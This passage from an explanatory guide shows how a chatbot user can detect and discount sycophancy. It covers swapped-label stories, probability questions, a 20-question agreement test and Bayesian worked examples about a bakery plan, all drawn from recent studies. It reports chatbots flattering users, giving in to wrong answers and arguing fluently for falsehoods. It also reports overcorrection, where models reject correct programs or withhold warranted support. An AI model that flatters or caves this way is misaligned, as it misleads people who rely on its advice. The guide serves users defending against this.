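A chatbot that clears both sides isn't always flattering them. It may think that neither behaved badly, which it couldn't say in the one-word verdict Klem and Peters required. The two versions of the story may also emphasize different facts. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the second problem by including both people's accounts in full and changing only which one is labeled "my." A user can do the same by pasting in both accounts and swapping the labels. To get a verdict, she can then call the two people A and B without saying which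 she is.

She should also repeat one version unchanged. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares how models respond when their answers are challenged with how they respond in a control without the challenge, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. If the chatbot gives different verdicts on the same story, a different verdict on the reversed story is weak evidence of flattery.

### Ask for a probability and what would change it

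A yes could mean 55% or 95%, and Crawford and Sobel's model showed how a friendly advisor can use that vagueness to hide what he thinks. This is harder to do if the client asks for a probability. She should ask before giving her own view, because Seo and colleagues found that a user's opinion raised AI models' confidence on difficult questions.

She should then ask which facts would change the estimate most. Suppose the chatbot gives the bakery a 60% chance, but says it would lower that to 40% if the rent were more than a tenth of sales. She can then check the rent. She can also test the chatbot by first saying only that she disagrees, and later telling it the real rent. Her disagreement should change the estimate little, if at all, but a rent above a tenth of sales should lower it to about 40%. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) draws the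 same distinction between giving in to a user and responding to evidence.

When she challenges an answer, she should let the chatbot reply at length. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models couldn't finish reasoning, giving in and correcting their own mistakes looked like a single tendency to change the answer. When models had enough room to reason, they corrected themselves more often than they gave in. Tests that force one-word replies may therefore make models look more easily swayed than they are in ordinary use.

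The case for asking an advisor for a probability rests more on logic than on experiments. An advisor can slant a probability as much as a yes, but you can compare it with the probability they give when they don't know which answer you want, and score it once you know the outcome.

### Check the reasons yourself

Reasons help only if the client can check them, since the chatbots in Jones and colleagues' experiments argued fluently for false answers. The woman can phone the landlord about the rent and open any document the chatbot cites to see whether it supports the claim.

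Asking for reasons can also change the verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether five models could tell if a program met its written requirements. The models often rejected correct programs, and asking them to also explain the verdict and propose a fix could make this much more common. They accepted fewer faulty programs when asked for this, but their explanations were sometimes inconsistent or wrong about the fault.

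*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) suggests asking the model to list what the program has to do and then check the program against each item, which reduced the problem. Similarly, the woman could ask the chatbot what a bakery needs in order to cover its costs before she shows it her plan, so that the plan doesn't influence the standard.

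### Be careful about asking for criticism

Telling a chatbot not to flatter has mixed results, which seem to depend on both the wording and the model. Doing so helped in Dubois and colleagues' experiment. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, also found that asking nine open models for an independent judgment tended to reduce sycophancy. But *SWAY* (2026) reports that the instruction "Do not be sycophantic" left many models largely unaffected and made some more sycophantic.

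When the instruction does work, it can overcorrect. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that such an instruction reduced how often models switched to the user's wrong answer by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning turned off, DeepSeek and Doubao also moved from a correct answer to an uncertain one about 21% of the time. Training can overcorrect too. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that models trained to be skeptical of users could reject true corrections as well as false ones.

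*FIGS* (2026) tested longer instructions on current models. A balanced instruction told the models to hold their position under pressure, keep their conclusions in proportion and acknowledge what the user had told them. It cut sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash, without making the models withhold warranted support more often. A strict instruction that required a neutral tone reduced sycophancy the most, by another 5 to 18 percentage points, but the models then withheld warranted support in 8% to 42% of test cases.

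Unwarranted criticism makes an advisor's no weaker evidence, just as flattery weakens its yes. Suppose an advisor has a competence of 0.9, but because the client has asked it to be tough, it objects to a third of the plans it would otherwise approve. It will say no to 93% of bad plans and 40% of good ones, so a no is only 2.33 times as likely for a bad plan as for a good one, instead of 9 times. A yes is still 9 times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one, because the advisor approved the plan despite being told to find fault. A client who asks for criticism should therefore give more weight to the advisor's approval than to its objections.

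### Measure how often the advisor simply agrees

A client can estimate how often a chatbot will agree with her just to please her by using questions whose answers she can look up. She should pick 20 yes-or-no questions, ideally from the subject she needs advice on, and ask each one neutrally in its own conversation. Then, in fresh conversations, she should state the wrong answer to each question and see whether the chatbot agrees.

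Suppose the advisor answers 18 of the 20 questions correctly when she asks neutrally, but endorses 8 of her 20 wrong answers. It would have got about 2 of those 8 wrong anyway, so her opinion made it wrong on about 6 of the 18 questions it would have got right. Its pleasing rate is about one third. Seo and colleagues calculate the same kind of share for their models and call it the sycophancy rate.

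By the formula for a pleasing advisor, this chatbot says yes 93% of the time when she is right and 40% of the time when she is wrong. Its yes therefore multiplies the odds that she is right by 0.93 / 0.40, or 2.33, the same as a yes from an unbiased advisor who is right 70% of the time. Its no still multiplies the odds that she is wrong by 9.

Twenty questions are enough to show that the chatbot tends to flatter her, but not how often. If it never flattered and was right 90% of the time, it would endorse 8 or more wrong answers in only about one of 2,400 such tests. But starting from a uniform prior, 8 out of 20 is consistent with a true endorsement rate anywhere from 22% to 62%. Even if its competence is exactly 0.9, its pleasing rate could be between 13% and 58%, and the likelihood ratio of its yes could be between 1.6 and 4.2. With 40 endorsements out of 100, that ratio's range would narrow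 to about 1.9 to 3.0.

The advisor's competence is also uncertain, because 18 right out of 20 is a short record. Its "no" could change the odds by a factor of anywhere from 2.3 to 32, but this example uses the round number 9.

### Why a trivia test may miss the problem

A chatbot that won't change its answer about a capital city to agree with you may still change its advice about a marriage. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad. They kept the choices on which a model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, then started a new conversation and stated a preference opposite to that answer. The models reversed their answers 32% of the time on relationships, compared with 13% on health and 7% on the environment. The rate varied from 5% to 56% between models.

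Some of those reversals may be reasonable, since what a person wants affects whether a choice is good for her. But Dubois and colleagues found more sycophancy on relationships and hobbies than on medical questions. Personal questions also tend to be emotional, and Huang and colleagues found that expressions of distress and requests for reassurance often made models more agreeable.

A factual test may even rank chatbots in the wrong order for social flattery. Klem and Peters describe two earlier tests of the same models, in which Gemini was the most sycophantic when tested on agreement about facts and the least when tested on social flattery. Even within medicine, sycophancy varied more between questions than between models, according to *Why LLMs Give In* (2026). The rate was 16.6% for questions about epidemiology and risk factors, and no more than 5.5% for any other category.

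The reversed-story test lets her estimate the chatbot's pleasing rate on personal matters, where she has no answer key. Suppose its candid verdict would be the same whoever told the story. The person that verdict favors will then always get a yes when telling the story, while the other person will get one only when the chatbot is flattering him. The share of disputes in which it sides with both is therefore its pleasing rate. If it backs both sides in 12 of 20 old disputes, its pleasing rate is about 60%, and with a competence of 0.9, its yes multiplies the odds that she is right by only 1.5. The estimate is rough because the two versions of a story rarely contain quite the same facts.

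### One plan and two advisors

Suppose the woman is 70% sure that her bakery will cover its costs, so her odds are 2.33 to 1. She tells the chatbot what she thinks, and it says yes. The chatbot has a competence of 0.9 and a pleasing rate of one third, so its yes multiplies her odds by 2.33, to 5.44 to 1. She is now 84% sure.

She then asks an accountant who is right 75% of the time and doesn't know her view or the chatbot's. He says no. If his errors are unrelated to the chatbot's, his answer divides her odds by 3, to 1.81, so her belief should be 64%, slightly below the 70% she started with. If she had counted one yes and one no as a tie, she would still be at 70%.

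The table shows how much would change if the chatbot had never heard her view.

| Chatbot's answer | Odds after the chatbot | Odds after the accountant's no | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, after hearing her view | 5.44 | 1.81 | 64% |
| Yes, without hearing her view | 21 | 7 | 88% |
| No, without hearing her view | 0.26 | 0.09 | 8% |

The 64% also relies on a pleasing rate that she measured with only 20 questions. The final figure could range from the mid-50s to the mid-70s, depending on how often the chatbot says yes.

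She can still find out what the chatbot would have said by describing the bakery neutrally in a fresh conversation. The new answer should replace the old one, and she shouldn't keep opening new conversations until she gets a yes. If the chatbot's candid judgment is stable, there is a 71% chance that it will say yes again, raising her belief to 88%, and a 29% chance that it will say no, lowering it to 8%. If she wants to be at least 75% sure before she signs a lease, she shouldn't sign at her current 64%, but she has good reason to ask again before giving up the site.
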